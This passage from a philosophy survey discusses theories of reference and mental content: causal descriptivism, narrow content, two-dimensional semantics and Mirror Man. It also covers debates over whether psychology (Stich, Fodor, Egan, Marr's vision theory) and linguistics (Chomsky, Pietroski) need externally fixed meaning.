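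Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe gave participants versions of the Twin Earth story in 2020. Participants tended to say that the liquid there was water in one sense but not in another. If the word has two senses, Putnam's second premise is true of only one of them. A weaker form of the argument could still succeed, because Oscar and Twin Oscar would each have a sense of "water" that applies to a different liquid.

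Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä reported in 2021 that people consider both appearance and underlying structure when they decide whether a new sample belongs to a familiar kind. Their answers varied by degree, depending on how similar the new sample was to the usual ones. Neither Putnam's theory nor a purely descriptive one predicts this. But externalism requires only that hidden structure makes some difference to what a word applies to, and the experiments found that it does. Toorman and Haukioja add that people treat words for natural kinds and words for artefacts differently in these sorting tasks, so the tasks seem to avoid the fault they found in the Gödel stories.

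Most of these participants will have learned at school that water is H₂O, so their answers are weak evidence about what "water" meant in 1750, when nobody could have cared about H₂O as such. Their answers also don't affect Putnam's argument about elms, which concerns people's reliance on experts rather than the importance of hidden structure.

Koch and Wiegmann, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, used Twin Earth stories to ask what happens to "water" or "salt" when speakers constantly apply the word to a different substance. Participants tended to think that the word comes to refer to the new substance. Burge and Boghossian had assumed the same about Oscar's words after he moves to Twin Earth. The result also favours Evans's and Devitt's versions of the causal theory over a strict rule that the first baptism fixes reference permanently. But like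 the question about John, it is evidence of what people think about reference, and the experiment did not test whether the participants' own words changed reference.

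## Causal descriptivism and narrow content

A philosopher can accept what Kripke and Putnam say about their cases and still think that something in a speaker's head determines what the speaker refers to. She may hold that speakers have in mind a description that mentions the causal chain, and that the chain matters only because of this description. Or she may hold that internal duplicates who refer to different things still share a content, and that their surroundings only determine what this content applies to.

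### Putting the chain into the description

The student who thinks that Teska Holm was a brutal sea captain is talking about the woman from the fishing village, because his use of the name traces back to her baptism. A causal descriptivist agrees that he refers to her, but says this is because he associates the name with a description that only she fits, roughly "whoever is at the origin of my use of this name". Kripke mentioned the idea in a footnote and credited it to Robert Nozick. Fred Kroon, David Lewis and Frank Jackson later defended versions of it, and Searle moved toward it in 1983.

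In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) held that Kripke had refuted only the kind of descriptivism that relies on "famous deeds and other distinctive peculiarities". Lewis's example of a better description is "the place I have heard of under the name 'Taromeo'". Hearing of a place is a causal relation to it, and Lewis refers readers to the causal theorists for an account of that relation.

Causal descriptions handle Kripke's cases well. A man who can say only that Feynman is a physicist has a description that fits one person, because his use of the name goes back to Feynman and not to Gell-Mann. A speaker's use of "Gödel" goes back to Gödel even if Schmidt wrote the proof. The name "Jonah" may go back to a real man although no fish ever swallowed him. A man who misremembers where he got "Cicero" still refers to the orator, as long as his description concerns where the name really came from.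 The epistemic argument also loses much of its force, since a speaker can perhaps know without research that, if Gödel existed, her use of "Gödel" goes back to him. The modal argument still applies, and a causal descriptivist has to answer it as other descriptivists do, for example by adding "actual" to the description.

"Madagascar" is a harder case for causal descriptivism because the name originated around Mogadishu, so the simple description picks out part of Somalia. For the description to pick out the island, a causal descriptivist has to replace "origin" with a better relation, such as Evans's dominant source or Devitt's pattern of groundings. She also has to exclude the chain that runs from the emperor Napoleon to someone who gives his name to a pet aardvark. The speaker's description therefore has to contain every repair that the causal theory needs.

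Causal descriptivists can explain why causal chains matter to reference. Lewis points out that we could have had a different, less convenient convention, on which a name refers to whoever did the famous deed, so something about us must explain why our names don't work that way. He also thinks it is common knowledge among speakers that names refer through causal chains, which a bare causal theory leaves unexplained. *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) gives a further reason to prefer causal descriptions, that they combine easily with others. For some names a non-causal description works better than a causal chain, and in some puzzling cases the two conflict. A cluster containing both kinds of description can allow for this.

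### An argument from Kripke's own concessions

Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, try to derive descriptivism from things that Kripke himself said about speakers' intentions. In outline:

1. If a speaker intends a word to refer to whatever has a certain property, then it refers to whatever has that property, and her intention explains why.
2. If a word refers to something because of an external relation between that thing and the speaker, such as a causal chain, then she intends the word to refer to whatever stands in that relation.
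3. So whenever an external relation seems to explain what a word refers to, the speaker has an intention that explains it.
4. So a property that the speaker associates with the word always helps to explain its reference, as descriptivists claim.

Kripke granted something like the first premise when he allowed that a speaker can decide to use "Gödel" for whoever wrote the proof. The second premise generalises his remark that someone who picks up a name from another speaker must intend to keep its reference.

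Devitt would reject the second premise, because he thinks this intention matters only when the speaker learns the name. Kipper and Soysal answer that Devitt's view would leave her unable to change what she means later. Burge's patient, for instance, could at first defer to doctors about "arthritis" and afterwards decide to use the word for ailments of the thigh as well. But Devitt can allow for this, because the patient's decision would start a new use of the word, as the aardvark's owner did with "Napoleon". Until he makes such a decision, the word keeps the reference he borrowed.

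Kipper and Soysal recognise that this is their opponents' best reply. On the weaker principle, an external relation fixes reference by default, unless the speaker intends something else and only that. Descriptivism does not follow from this principle. They try to restore the stronger premise by counting some of the speaker's dispositions as intentions, which makes it harder to find a speaker who has none. But such an intention may be nothing like a description she has in mind. Donnellan's half-asleep child, who says "Tom is a nice man", may well be disposed to follow other people's use of the name, but it is hard to believe that he has a view about what makes it Tom's name.

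### What speakers know without being able to say it

The child's case also illustrates a more general objection. If the description has to mention the right causal relation, every competent speaker must know what that relation is. Raatikainen, following Devitt and Sterelny, doubts that anyone does. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether the relation involves one baptism or many, and whether a baptism can be accidental.

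In *What Are Proper Names for?*, Jackson replies that the knowledge is tacit, like knowledge of grammar. English speakers can tell that "We is here" is wrong even if they cannot state the rule. Similarly, they can hear a story and say whether Gödel or someone else would have written the proof if the story were true. Some pattern guides these answers, and Jackson takes it to be the description that speakers associate with the name.

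Opponents say that speakers have only a skill, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Jackson finds this implausible because we can judge who "Gödel" refers to from a written description of a case, while a cyclist usually cannot pick out the right way of riding from descriptions alone. He also mentions the people who travelled to a conference in Kirchberg. They found the place after reading or hearing its name, and each knew what made them think they had arrived.

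The travellers knew things about Kirchberg, but this doesn't show that what they knew made the name refer to it. They could have relied on timetables and road signs, and therefore on other people's uses of the name. The comparison with grammar is more promising, but it makes descriptivism very hard to refute. If a speaker's description is whatever pattern lies behind her judgements about cases, then no case she can judge could count against the theory. Kripke saw that some version of descriptivism would be trivially true in this way if anyone found a theory of names that did not presuppose reference. He was attacking philosophers who thought the description was something a speaker could give when asked who Napoleon was.

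Jackson also relies on "widespread agreement" that Schmidt is not the referent of "Gödel", but experimenters have found much less agreement. If a speaker's judgements reveal the description she associates with a name, then two Americans who answer the Gödel question differently may refer to different people by "Gödel" whenever the facts are like those in the story. Jackson could say that some of them misunderstood the question. They probably did, but then judgements about cases are a less direct guide to what speakers tacitly know.

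### Whether the description does any work

A description such as "the person 'Gödel' refers to" cannot explain what "Gödel" refers to, because it presupposes the answer. "The person at the origin of my use of 'Gödel'" avoids this circularity if the speaker can specify the right kind of causal chain without mentioning reference. Kripke's own account of the chain does mention reference, since it requires people to intend to keep the name's reference. As Lewis notes, Kripke admitted that a causal theory of names could be turned into a description theory, but doubted that anyone could state either theory without circularity.

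Searle tried to avoid the circle by letting ignorant speakers use the circular description and defer to others who have a more substantial one. Raatikainen objects that the name then has different meanings for the two groups. He also thinks this kind of competence is too easy to acquire. Suppose Jack speaks no French but associates every French name and general term with the description "whatever this word refers to" or "whatever this word is true of". He can now use all of them to refer to things, according to the circular version of the theory.

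Even if the causal description is not circular, it may be redundant, because the causal relation between a name and its bearer seems to be enough without a description of it. Martí develops this objection in *Names, descriptions and causal descriptions* using the example of baptisms. When a mother names her baby, there is no causal chain yet for a description to mention. A causal descriptivist might therefore say that the mother tacitly knows the conventions for naming, and that a description of these conventions fixes the reference. But this works only if following the conventions is already a way of giving someone a name. In that case, the mother names her baby by following them with suitable beliefs and intentions, and the description is unnecessary. Martí adds that knowing how to follow a convention is different from knowing the description of it that an anthropologist might write.

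Lewis would answer that the conventions exist only because speakers have the knowledge and expectations that sustain them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks causal chains matter to reference regardless of what people do, but it explains less than Lewis needs. In football, a ball that crosses the line counts as a goal only because people accept the rule, but whether a particular shot was a goal depends on where the ball went, not on a description in the striker's head. Likewise, speakers' collective knowledge may explain why causal chains matter, while the chain alone settles whom the student refers to.

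Causal descriptions are also poor candidates for the meanings of names. "Köln" and "Cologne" are the German and English names for the same city, and most people would say they have the same meaning. But the descriptions "the origin of my use of 'Köln'" and "the origin of my use of 'Cologne'" differ in meaning because they mention different words. Kroon and Jackson avoid this difficulty by offering a theory only of what fixes reference. As Raatikainen points out, they then lose the descriptivist answer to the puzzle about "Hesperus is Phosphorus", a consequence Kroon accepts.

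### Why descriptions cannot fix everything

A description consists of words, and those words need referents too. Lewis granted that descriptions can add new names to a language whose other words already refer to things. But Putnam had argued that if descriptions had to fix the reference of every word at once, there would always be far too many ways to assign referents so that everything we say is true.

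One way to see this is to swap two objects, such as the dentist Weber and the Eiffel Tower. Let "Weber" refer to the tower. Let "dentist" be true of the tower and of all the dentists except Weber, and change every other word to match. With p for the swap, a name a and a general term F, we get:

a's referent is in F's extension ↔ p(a's referent) is in p(F's extension)

So "Weber is a dentist" is true on the new interpretation if and only if it was true on the old one, and the same goes for every other sentence. This includes "Weber is the cause of my use of 'Weber'", because the swap also changes what "cause" is true of. Adding a causal description to what speakers say or think therefore cannot rule out the absurd interpretation.

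Lewis concluded that something other than our descriptions must limit what words can refer to. If the limit is causal, causes themselves must impose it, and describing them is not enough. Lewis therefore advised causal theorists not to give up their theory for causal descriptivism. He preferred causal descriptivism himself because he favored a different limit, taken from G. H. Merrill. On this view, some things and classes are better suited to be referents than others because they correspond to real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is better than the class of green things, and both are far better than the class containing the Eiffel Tower and every dentist except Weber.

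If some referents are naturally more eligible than others, this limit on reference lies outside the speaker's mind. Lewis, one of the main defenders of causal descriptivism, endorsed Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". So his version of the theory is not a form of internalism about reference. An internalist who wants more from the theory has to explain what the shared description contributes to the thoughts of two people who refer to different things.

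### Fodor's functions

Jackson discusses a world whose history consists of two exactly similar halves, one after the other, each with its own Kirchberg and its own Jackson. Both Jacksons associate the same descriptions with the name "Kirchberg", yet they refer to different towns. An opponent will say that the descriptions therefore do not determine reference. Jackson replies that the two men use the same rule for finding the referent from the speaker's position in the world, but apply it from different positions, much as two people who say "I have a beard" represent themselves in the same way.

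After Putnam's essay, many philosophers looked for a simpler belief that Oscar and Twin Oscar could share, such as the belief that a colourless, odourless, drinkable liquid is wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with this. Burge thought that his kind of argument also applied to concepts of observable properties, such as being colourless. Even if those concepts don't depend on the thinker's surroundings, the belief also contains the concept of a liquid, which may. If we remove every concept that might depend on the thinker's surroundings, too little may be left to say what the twins believe.

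In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that what the twins share is a function, which assigns a wide content to each set of surroundings. For the thought that each of them expresses by "water is wet", it gives:

| The thinker's surroundings | Wide content of the thought |
|---|---|
| Earth, with H₂O in its rivers | that water is wet |
| Twin Earth, with XYZ in its rivers | that twater is wet |

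Oscar's thought has the content in the first row because he lives on Earth. If he had grown up on Twin Earth with the same internal history, his thought would have had the content in the second row. The whole table applies to both men's thoughts, and Fodor counted this as their narrow content. He could not express this content in a sentence, because any sentence we use has the wide content our own surroundings give it.

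Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function is not a content. A content represents the world as being a certain way, so the thought is true if the world is that way and false otherwise. Fodor's function only maps places to the contents the thought would have there. By itself, it is neither true nor false of anything. Stalnaker thought Fodor had described only syntax, the role that an uninterpreted symbol plays in the twins' thinking.

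The objection is strong because such functions are easy to find. The printed letters "Gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. Every copy of the letters shares this function from languages to meanings, but no one would call it the meaning of the ink. Fodor's function may still be useful for classifying mental states, and there is a separate argument that psychology needs such a classification. But the function is not enough if narrow content is supposed to capture how the twins take the world to be.

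### Two ways of asking whether "water is H₂O" is true

The philosopher David Chalmers, like Jackson and Lewis, uses a theory called two-dimensional semantics to derive real truth conditions from a function like Fodor's. The theory lets us consider a possible situation in two ways. We can suppose that it is our actual situation, which affects what our words refer to, or we can describe it using our words with the reference they already have.

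The rows of the table below show which liquid actually fills the speaker's rivers, and so what her word "water" refers to. The columns show which situation she is describing. The entries give the truth value of "water is H₂O", leaving aside whether the liquid exists in the situation described.

| | Describing a situation with H₂O in the rivers | Describing a situation with XYZ in the rivers |
|---|---|---|
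| If the speaker's own rivers contain H₂O | true | true |
| If the speaker's own rivers contain XYZ | false | false |

Oscar's word refers to H₂O, so the first row applies to him and his sentence is true in every situation, as Kripke and Putnam thought. Twin Oscar's word refers to XYZ, which could not have been H₂O, so the second row applies to him and his sentence is false in every situation. The two sentences therefore have different wide contents, which the two rows give.

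The other reading takes the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where the situation described is also the one the speaker is supposed to be in. Here the sentence is true if the clear, drinkable liquid around the speaker is H₂O, and false if it is XYZ. This reading is the same for both men. If V(a, w) is the truth value of the sentence when the speaker is in situation a and describes situation w, the two readings are:

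wide content for a speaker in a: the situations w in which V(a, w) is true

shared content: the situations w in which V(w, w) is true

Chalmers calls the shared intension primary and the other secondary. Jackson calls them the A-intension and the C-intension. Each situation has to include a marked thinker and time, since "the liquid around here" picks out nothing without them. Philosophers call a situation marked in this way a centred world.

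The primary intension is a reply to Stalnaker and Block because it divides the ways things might be into those that fit the thought and those that do not. It also explains how "water is H₂O" can be necessary even though chemists had to discover it. The first row shows the necessity, and the chemists discovered that our situation is the top left cell rather than the bottom right. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" works the same way, since the two names have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions. The primary intensions differ because the brightest body in the evening sky might have turned out not to be the brightest in the morning sky.

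Jackson thinks the shared content is what a speaker really says about the world. An opinion about how things are is an opinion about which situation one is in, and this is what the diagonal gives. In the slides for *Seminar four*, Jackson (2006) therefore claimed that Twin Earth does not support the view that content is wide. *What Are Proper Names for?* supports this with the story of Fred, who hears in a lecture that someone called Matthew Flinders was the first to sail round Australia, and works out that Flinders must be dead. According to Jackson, the evidence entitles Fred only to believe that somebody who fits what the lecturer said is dead, and using a name cannot give him any further information.

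An externalist can accept this account of Fred's evidence and still hold that his belief is about Flinders. Testimony can let someone think about a particular man even if another man could have produced exactly the same evidence. The example makes it plausible that Fred's belief has descriptive content, which is all that a defender of narrow content needs, but it does not show that the belief has no other content.

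The description is easy to supply for water because everyone knows so much about it. Raatikainen asks us to imagine medieval peasants who have heard a priest read about spikenard, myrrh and aloes in the Song of Songs, and who may not know whether these are plants or metals. They have nothing like "the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers" to put on the diagonal. Chalmers can instead use a description such as "what the people I got the word from call 'spikenard'". The peasants share this description with their internal duplicates, but it captures very little of how they take the world to be.

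Jackson accepts a similar result about a man who has picked up the word "quark" from physicists without understanding it. On Jackson's view, when this man says that quarks exist, he expresses only the belief that there are things physicists call "quarks". This is partly right, since he has not learned what took physicists decades to find out. But if a physicist later told him that quarks do not exist, the two would seem to disagree about quarks, not about a word. Wide content explains this better. Chalmers concedes that primary intensions vary from speaker to speaker and do not serve as public meanings. This is not a serious problem for a theory of what goes on in individual minds, but it means we also need wide content to explain what people communicate to each other.

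It is also unclear whether the primary intension is narrow. We specified the diagonal with words such as "liquid", "river" and "drinkable". If Burge is right that a thinker's surroundings affect concepts like these too, Oscar and a duplicate might sort the possible situations differently. Chalmers needs some basic concepts whose contents are the same for all duplicates, and conscious experience is the most obvious source of them.

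### Content from experience

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that a person's conscious experience is enough to give some of her mental states content, whatever her surroundings. This view is called phenomenal intentionality. If a woman seems to see a red apple on a table, her experience presents the world as containing something red and round in front of her. A duplicate who was hallucinating would have exactly the same experience, presenting the same scene, even though the scene was not there. On this view, all other content, including wide content, derives from experience.

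Farkas holds a view of this kind and uses it to define "internal". Two people are duplicates in the relevant sense if everything seems the same to them, whether or not their bodies are alike. This solves her problem of the two patients with different kinds of "meningitis". The bacteria count as external because they make no difference to how things seem to the patients.

The view is most plausible for perception. If a thinker cannot tell elms from beeches, it is less clear what experience could contribute to her thought that there are elms in the park. The words "elm" and "beech" sound different in her head, but the difference has nothing to do with trees. A defender of the view can say that the thinker thinks of elms as the trees that experts call by that name, but this raises the difficulties about spikenard and quarks again. The defender would also have to explain how experience gives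 someone the concepts of an expert and of calling something by a name.

### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne criticised all these proposals in their 2018 book *Narrow Content*. They grant that one can easily assign contents to thoughts so that duplicates always get the same content, for example by giving every thought the same one. But they deny that any such assignment is of theoretical interest, since contents ought, among other things, to help determine which thoughts are true.

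Defenders of narrow content already allow that truth depends on more than content. When two people think "I am tired", one may be right and the other wrong, because the content is evaluated at a centred world, which is a world with a designated thinker and time. Oscar and Twin Oscar can likewise have thoughts with the same content but different truth values, because they are different thinkers in different places.

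Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's main counterexample puts both duplicates into one head. Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical body and brain, so that whatever happens in one half also happens in the other. Suppose that there are two apples in front of him, one on each side, which look exactly alike except that one is wax. He thinks of each apple that it is real, with one thought in each half of his brain. The argument is then:

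1. The narrow content of a thought, together with the thinker, the time and the world, settles whether the thought is true.
2. Duplicate thoughts have the same narrow content.
3. Mirror Man's two thoughts are duplicates, and he has them at the same time in the same world.
4. So they are either both true or both false.
5. But one is true and the other is false.

If the example is possible, a defender has to give up the first or the second claim.

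The most natural reply is to add something to the centre. Chalmers had already done this for David Austin's example of a person who looks through two tubes, one for each eye, and sees two red spots that look the same. Chalmers suggested that a centred world can mark particular experiences as well as a thinker and a time. Mirror Man's two thoughts would then have the same content but be centred on different experiences, so one could be true and the other false. Jackson's account of names already contains something similar, because it ties a name's reference on an occasion to that particular use.

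This reply has some basis, since "I" needs a thinker to have a referent and "that apple" needs an experience of an apple. But the defender has to say where the additions to the centre stop. If the centre could include the thought itself along with all its external relations, a single rule, "true if this thought is true", would serve as the content of every thought. That content would be perfectly narrow but would give no information about what anyone thinks. Each addition shifts more of the difference between thoughts from their content to their position in the world.

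Another reply is that the two thoughts are not duplicates, because one apple looks to be on the left and the other on the right. This suits philosophers who define duplicates by how things seem. Geometry also gives it some support, since a left glove is not an exact copy of a right one. Opponents could change the example to a creature whose two halves are exact copies rather than mirror images. It would then be harder to say how its two experiences differ, but also harder to believe that it has one mind rather than two.

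A defender can also give up the first claim and accept that narrow content does not determine truth, even relative to a centred world. Narrow content would then be something like Fodor's function, and she would have to show that psychology needs it even though it is not a content in Stalnaker's sense.

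## Whether the sciences of mind and language need external meaning

When Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty, they reach for their glasses in exactly the same way. Whatever makes one arm move also makes the other move, and it doesn't seem to matter that one glass contains H₂O and the other XYZ. A psychologist could therefore explain the movement while ignoring any difference in what the two men are thinking about, even if externalists are right that there is one. Some linguists similarly think that a science of language can study what words mean without asking what they refer to.

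### Stich's replicas

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) imagined a technology for copying living people atom for atom. Under his principle of psychological autonomy, a theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person must share with such a replica. This rules out remembering, because a man who once drank a particular wine remembers drinking it, while a replica of him made this morning only seems to remember. Yet both will say yes if asked whether they have tasted it, so whether the memory is real does not affect the answer.

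Stich argued that many beliefs fail the same test. Suppose Stich has a double on a distant planet who has also heard lectures on names by a man called "Saul Kripke". Our Kripke was born in Nebraska, but the double's was born in that planet's South Dakota. Both Stich and the double say "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska", and only Stich is right. The argument is:

1. An explanation of behaviour may use only properties that replicas share.
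2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they do not have the same belief.
3. So Stich and the double do not share the belief that Kripke was born in Nebraska.
4. So that belief cannot help to explain what Stich does.

Stich admitted that ordinary judgement does not settle the second premise. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next election, we can say either that they believe the same thing or that they believe different things. Stich defended the premise with the theory that having a belief is being related to something that represents the world a certain way, and so is either true or false.

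The argument threatens explanations that appeal to beliefs, as well as externalism. What replicas share may not settle whom their thoughts are about or whether those thoughts are true, and Stich saw little reason to call the shared state a belief. But we explain a great deal by beliefs. For example, a man watching television runs to the phone because he believes he has won the lottery. If the first premise rules out most explanations of this kind, we need a good reason to accept it.

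*Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* attributes the appeal of individualism to the idea that what people do depends on the mental states they are in, not on how they came to be in them. A person's history can affect her behaviour only by leaving some trace inside her. This is true, but it concerns what causes her behaviour, and it does not follow that psychologists must classify her states only by what is inside her.

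### Fodor's argument from causal powers

In 1987 Fodor tried to close this gap with an argument about science in general:

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, that is, by what they would cause in any situation the laws of nature allow.
2. A person's surroundings can affect the causal powers of her mental states only by affecting her body.
3. So the mental states of physical duplicates have the same causal powers.
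4. So a scientific psychology should classify them as the same.

Fodor illustrated this by defining every particle in the universe as an H-particle while his coin is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning the coin over changes every H-particle into a T-particle, but this is irrelevant to physics because it does not change what any particle can do. He thought the difference between the twins' thoughts was just as irrelevant to psychology.

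One could object that the twins behave differently, since Oscar asks for water and Twin Oscar asks for twater. Fodor replied that their brain states would then have different effects too, so we would have to say the brain states differ, although the example assumes they are alike. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, answers Fodor with two physically identical answering machines. One, made for single people, greets callers with "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and says "Isle of View". The machines make the same sounds but produce different messages, and nobody concludes that they must differ inside.

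The example shows that we can classify effects by their setting without supposing that their causes differ. It does not prove that externalists are right about the mind, because if identical machines can produce different messages, people in the same mental state can also make different requests.

Egan also notes that sciences often classify things by their history. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Nobody thinks this means the ancestors act on the living animals from a distance. As Burge put it, "Causation is local", but how we classify what a person perceives or does may still depend on her surroundings. *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism* (1993) likewise finds that general claims about science or causation provide no sound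 argument for individualism, the internalist view of psychological states.

Fodor tried again in 1991 with a test for when a difference counts as a difference in causal powers. The difference does not count if its link to the effect is only conceptual. For example, a woman with a sister gives birth to a girl who is somebody's niece, while her duplicate, who has no siblings and whose husband has none, gives birth to a girl who is nobody's niece. Having a sister doesn't give the first woman a special power to produce nieces. Similarly, Fodor thought, it is no discovery that thoughts about water lead to requests for water. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interpreted the test inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claimed.

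Egan thinks the only trouble with H-particles is that they explain nothing physicists cannot already explain. The same could be true of wide content, which depends on a thinker's surroundings. In an example Egan takes from the philosopher Brian Loar, we find a diary that comes from either Earth or Twin Earth. One entry reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the writer stayed on the beach, although we don't know which liquid was in the sea. If we gave one explanation for Earth and another for Twin Earth, we would miss what the two writers have in common.

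Loar's other example concerns Paul, an English speaker who believes he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite", does not realise that this is the French word for arthritis, and decides that he has that as well. He also believes he should take aspirin for what he calls "arthritis" in English. Only the belief he would express with the English word leads him to take aspirin. So to explain what Paul does, we need to know how he thinks of the disease as well as which disease he is thinking of. An externalist can accept this, but must still say what the disease itself adds to the explanation.

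### Why the arm moves, and where the person ends up

One possible answer is that states with wide content cause behaviour because the underlying brain states do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we similarly say that a mosquito bite causes swelling, though a mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. But the condition of the skin alone seems to cause the swelling, and an internalist will say that the state of the brain alone causes the behaviour.

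The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a better answer in 1988 by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a visitor presses a button and the doorbell rings, the press is the triggering cause of the ringing. The electrician's work years earlier is a structuring cause, because it explains why the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage. According to Dretske, something similar happens when a child learns to reach for a glass. A certain brain state usually occurs when there is water in front of her, and reaching then gets her a drink. In time that state comes to control her arm. It triggers the movement, but the fact that it indicated water helps to explain why it now has this effect.

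Dretske's account gives outside facts a role in explaining behaviour without action at a distance, but it does less to explain why the difference between water and twater should matter. XYZ also quenches thirst, so a child on Twin Earth would have learned to reach in the same way. Davidson's swamp replica is another difficulty, since it would reach for a glass just as Davidson did, although it has never learned anything. Its movement would have a trigger but no explanation in terms of what its states indicated in the past. That is acceptable if we want to know how a habit arose, but a psychologist who wants to know only how the arm moves now does not need the history.

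Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that wide content is more useful for explaining actions that take time, because they involve complicated interactions with the world. Suppose a woman wants to see her dentist, Weber. Her first step out of the door depends only on the state of her body and the floor under her feet. But if Weber has moved, she will go to his new address, and if he is ill, she will come back another day. If we know that she wants to see Weber, we can predict that she will end up seeing him, even if we don't know which streets she will take. Her duplicate in a distant town may take the same first steps but end up seeing a different dentist.

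An internalist could predict all this from the woman's inner state and a full description of the town. But nobody has such a description, and we do not need one if we know whom she wants to see. This seems to me the best reason to keep wide content in everyday and social psychology, though it does not show that a theory of how the brain works needs it.

### The dispute over Marr's theory of vision

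Burge replied to Stich and Fodor that one of the most successful theories in psychology already relied on external content. In *Vision*, published in 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr asked how the visual system works out the shapes of things from the flat images on the retinas. Many different scenes could produce the same image. Morton explains in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* that Marr's answer depended on "natural constraints", regularities in the physical environment.

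The visual system assumes, for example, that if a pattern of moving points could come from a single rigid object, it does. Shimon Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine the three-dimensional structure of a rigid object. The assumption works well in our world because most things keep their shape as they move, but it would often fail in a world where most things changed shape.

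Burge argued in 1986 that the theory is therefore externalist:

1. Marr's theory explains vision partly by what visual states represent.
2. What they represent depends on what normally causes them.
3. In other surroundings, different things could normally cause the same states without any difference in the person's body.
4. So her visual states would represent different things there.
5. So the theory distinguishes between states of people who are alike inside.

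Suppose thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state. Occasionally a crack of the same shape causes it, and the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. In surroundings where light behaves differently, cracks might normally cause the same state. Burge would say that the state represents a crack there, so a person who sees a crack is making no mistake.

Gabriel Segal rejected the second premise. He held that the state represents the same thing in both places, a thin dark mark that could be either a shadow or a crack. This content is narrow because duplicates share it. It is a natural description of this case, but Egan objects that such a content would have to cover every possible normal cause of the state. Such a long list seems unlikely to explain anything that a simple description of the image could not.

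Egan herself objects to the first premise. Marr described what the visual system computes, the procedure it uses, and the nerve cells that carry the procedure out. If we moved a person to Burge's other surroundings, none of these would change, and Marr's theory would still be true of her. According to Egan, descriptions of what the states represent are not part of the theory, but they make it easier to follow and show how the computation helps people get about in a world like ours. Some items the visual system works on do not stand for anything in the scene. Zero-crossings, for example, mark sudden changes of brightness in the image, and Marr said that those from a single channel had no physical meaning.

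Lumen Learning's *Concepts and Content* describes a later version of Egan's view, in which the same mechanism could in principle be part of the visual or the auditory system. A theorist would say that it represented something visible in the first case and something audible in the second, though the computation was the same.

In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge says that psychologists of perception try to explain when people see accurately and when they suffer illusions. He says the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". We cannot tell from a description of nerve cells alone what would count as getting it right, because the description leaves out what the person is looking at.

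Egan can agree that explaining why someone sees correctly requires mentioning the surroundings. The disagreement is about whether this explanation is part of the theory of vision or, as Egan holds, an application of it. Egan's view fits Marr's account of the computation better, since that account would be just as true in a world of jelly. But much of what people want from a science of vision is an explanation of success and error, which requires external content. Egan accepts that the choice depends on a theory's aims. Social psychologists, who want to explain how people behave in a particular setting, are unlikely to classify mental states only by what is inside the person.

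### Chomsky on London and tea

In essays from the 1990s, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected to externalism about words. He wanted to explain the faculty of language, the part of the mind that allows a child to acquire a grammar and understand sentences she has never heard. In his view, explaining this faculty does not require a relation between words and things. He held that people use words to refer, but that the words themselves do not refer to anything, a distinction Strawson had drawn in 1950.

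Chomsky's best-known example is "London". A speaker can complain that London is unhappy, ugly and polluted, and suggest knocking it down and rebuilding it a hundred miles away. The complaint is about unhappy people, ugly buildings and polluted air, and a rebuilt London might keep none of them. Chomsky doubted that any one thing in the world could have all these properties. He concluded that the name does not stand for such a thing, although people talk about London without difficulty.

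An externalist can reply that some things really are this complicated. A company can be in debt, have a leaking roof and move to another town, and we still count it as one company. She can also agree that people, rather than words, refer. The recursive rule for names is about uses of a name, and it explains how a student who uses "Teska Holm" comes to be talking about a particular woman. Chomsky's example does not show that this explanation is wrong.

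Chomsky uses an example about tea to argue against Putnam. If you fill a cup from the tap, it contains water, but if you then dip a tea bag in it, it contains tea. Suppose the water company puts tea in the reservoir to purify the supply. The liquid from the tap is still water, even if a chemist could not tell it from the tea in the cup. So chemical structure alone does not determine what people call water, as Malt's study of ordinary liquids also suggested.

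This is a good objection to the view that hidden structure always decides what a kind word applies to. It is a much weaker objection to externalism, because the two cups differ only in where their contents came from, which is also a fact outside the speaker's head. Chomsky could answer that the liquid's origin matters only because something in the speaker's mind makes it matter. Her mind would then supply the rule for using "water", but the liquid's history would still decide whether the word applies to this cup.

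### Meanings as instructions

The philosopher and linguist Paul Pietroski has developed Chomsky's approach into a theory of what meanings are. He proposes that the meaning of a word is an instruction for finding a concept in one's mind, and the meaning of a phrase is an instruction for building a more complex concept from simpler ones. A single word can lead to several related concepts. When we say that a book weighs a kilo, we are thinking of a paper object, but when we say that it is badly argued, we are thinking of a text. On this theory, "book" need not have one extension that covers both.

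Davidson and Lewis thought that a theory of meaning should give the conditions under which each sentence is true. Pietroski denies that sentences have such conditions. People can use sentences to say true or false things, but he thinks the truth of what they say depends on how they use the sentences as well as on what the sentences mean.

The theory works best for explaining which readings a sentence can have. "Anna saw a boy walking to the station" can mean that she saw a boy who was on his way there, or that she saw him make the walk. If we replace "walking" with "walk", only the second reading remains. "This is the station that Anna saw a boy walking to" also has only the second reading. It is not odd to see a boy who is on his way to a station, so facts about boys and stations cannot explain why the first reading is missing. The explanation has to come from how the grammar puts the sentence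 together.

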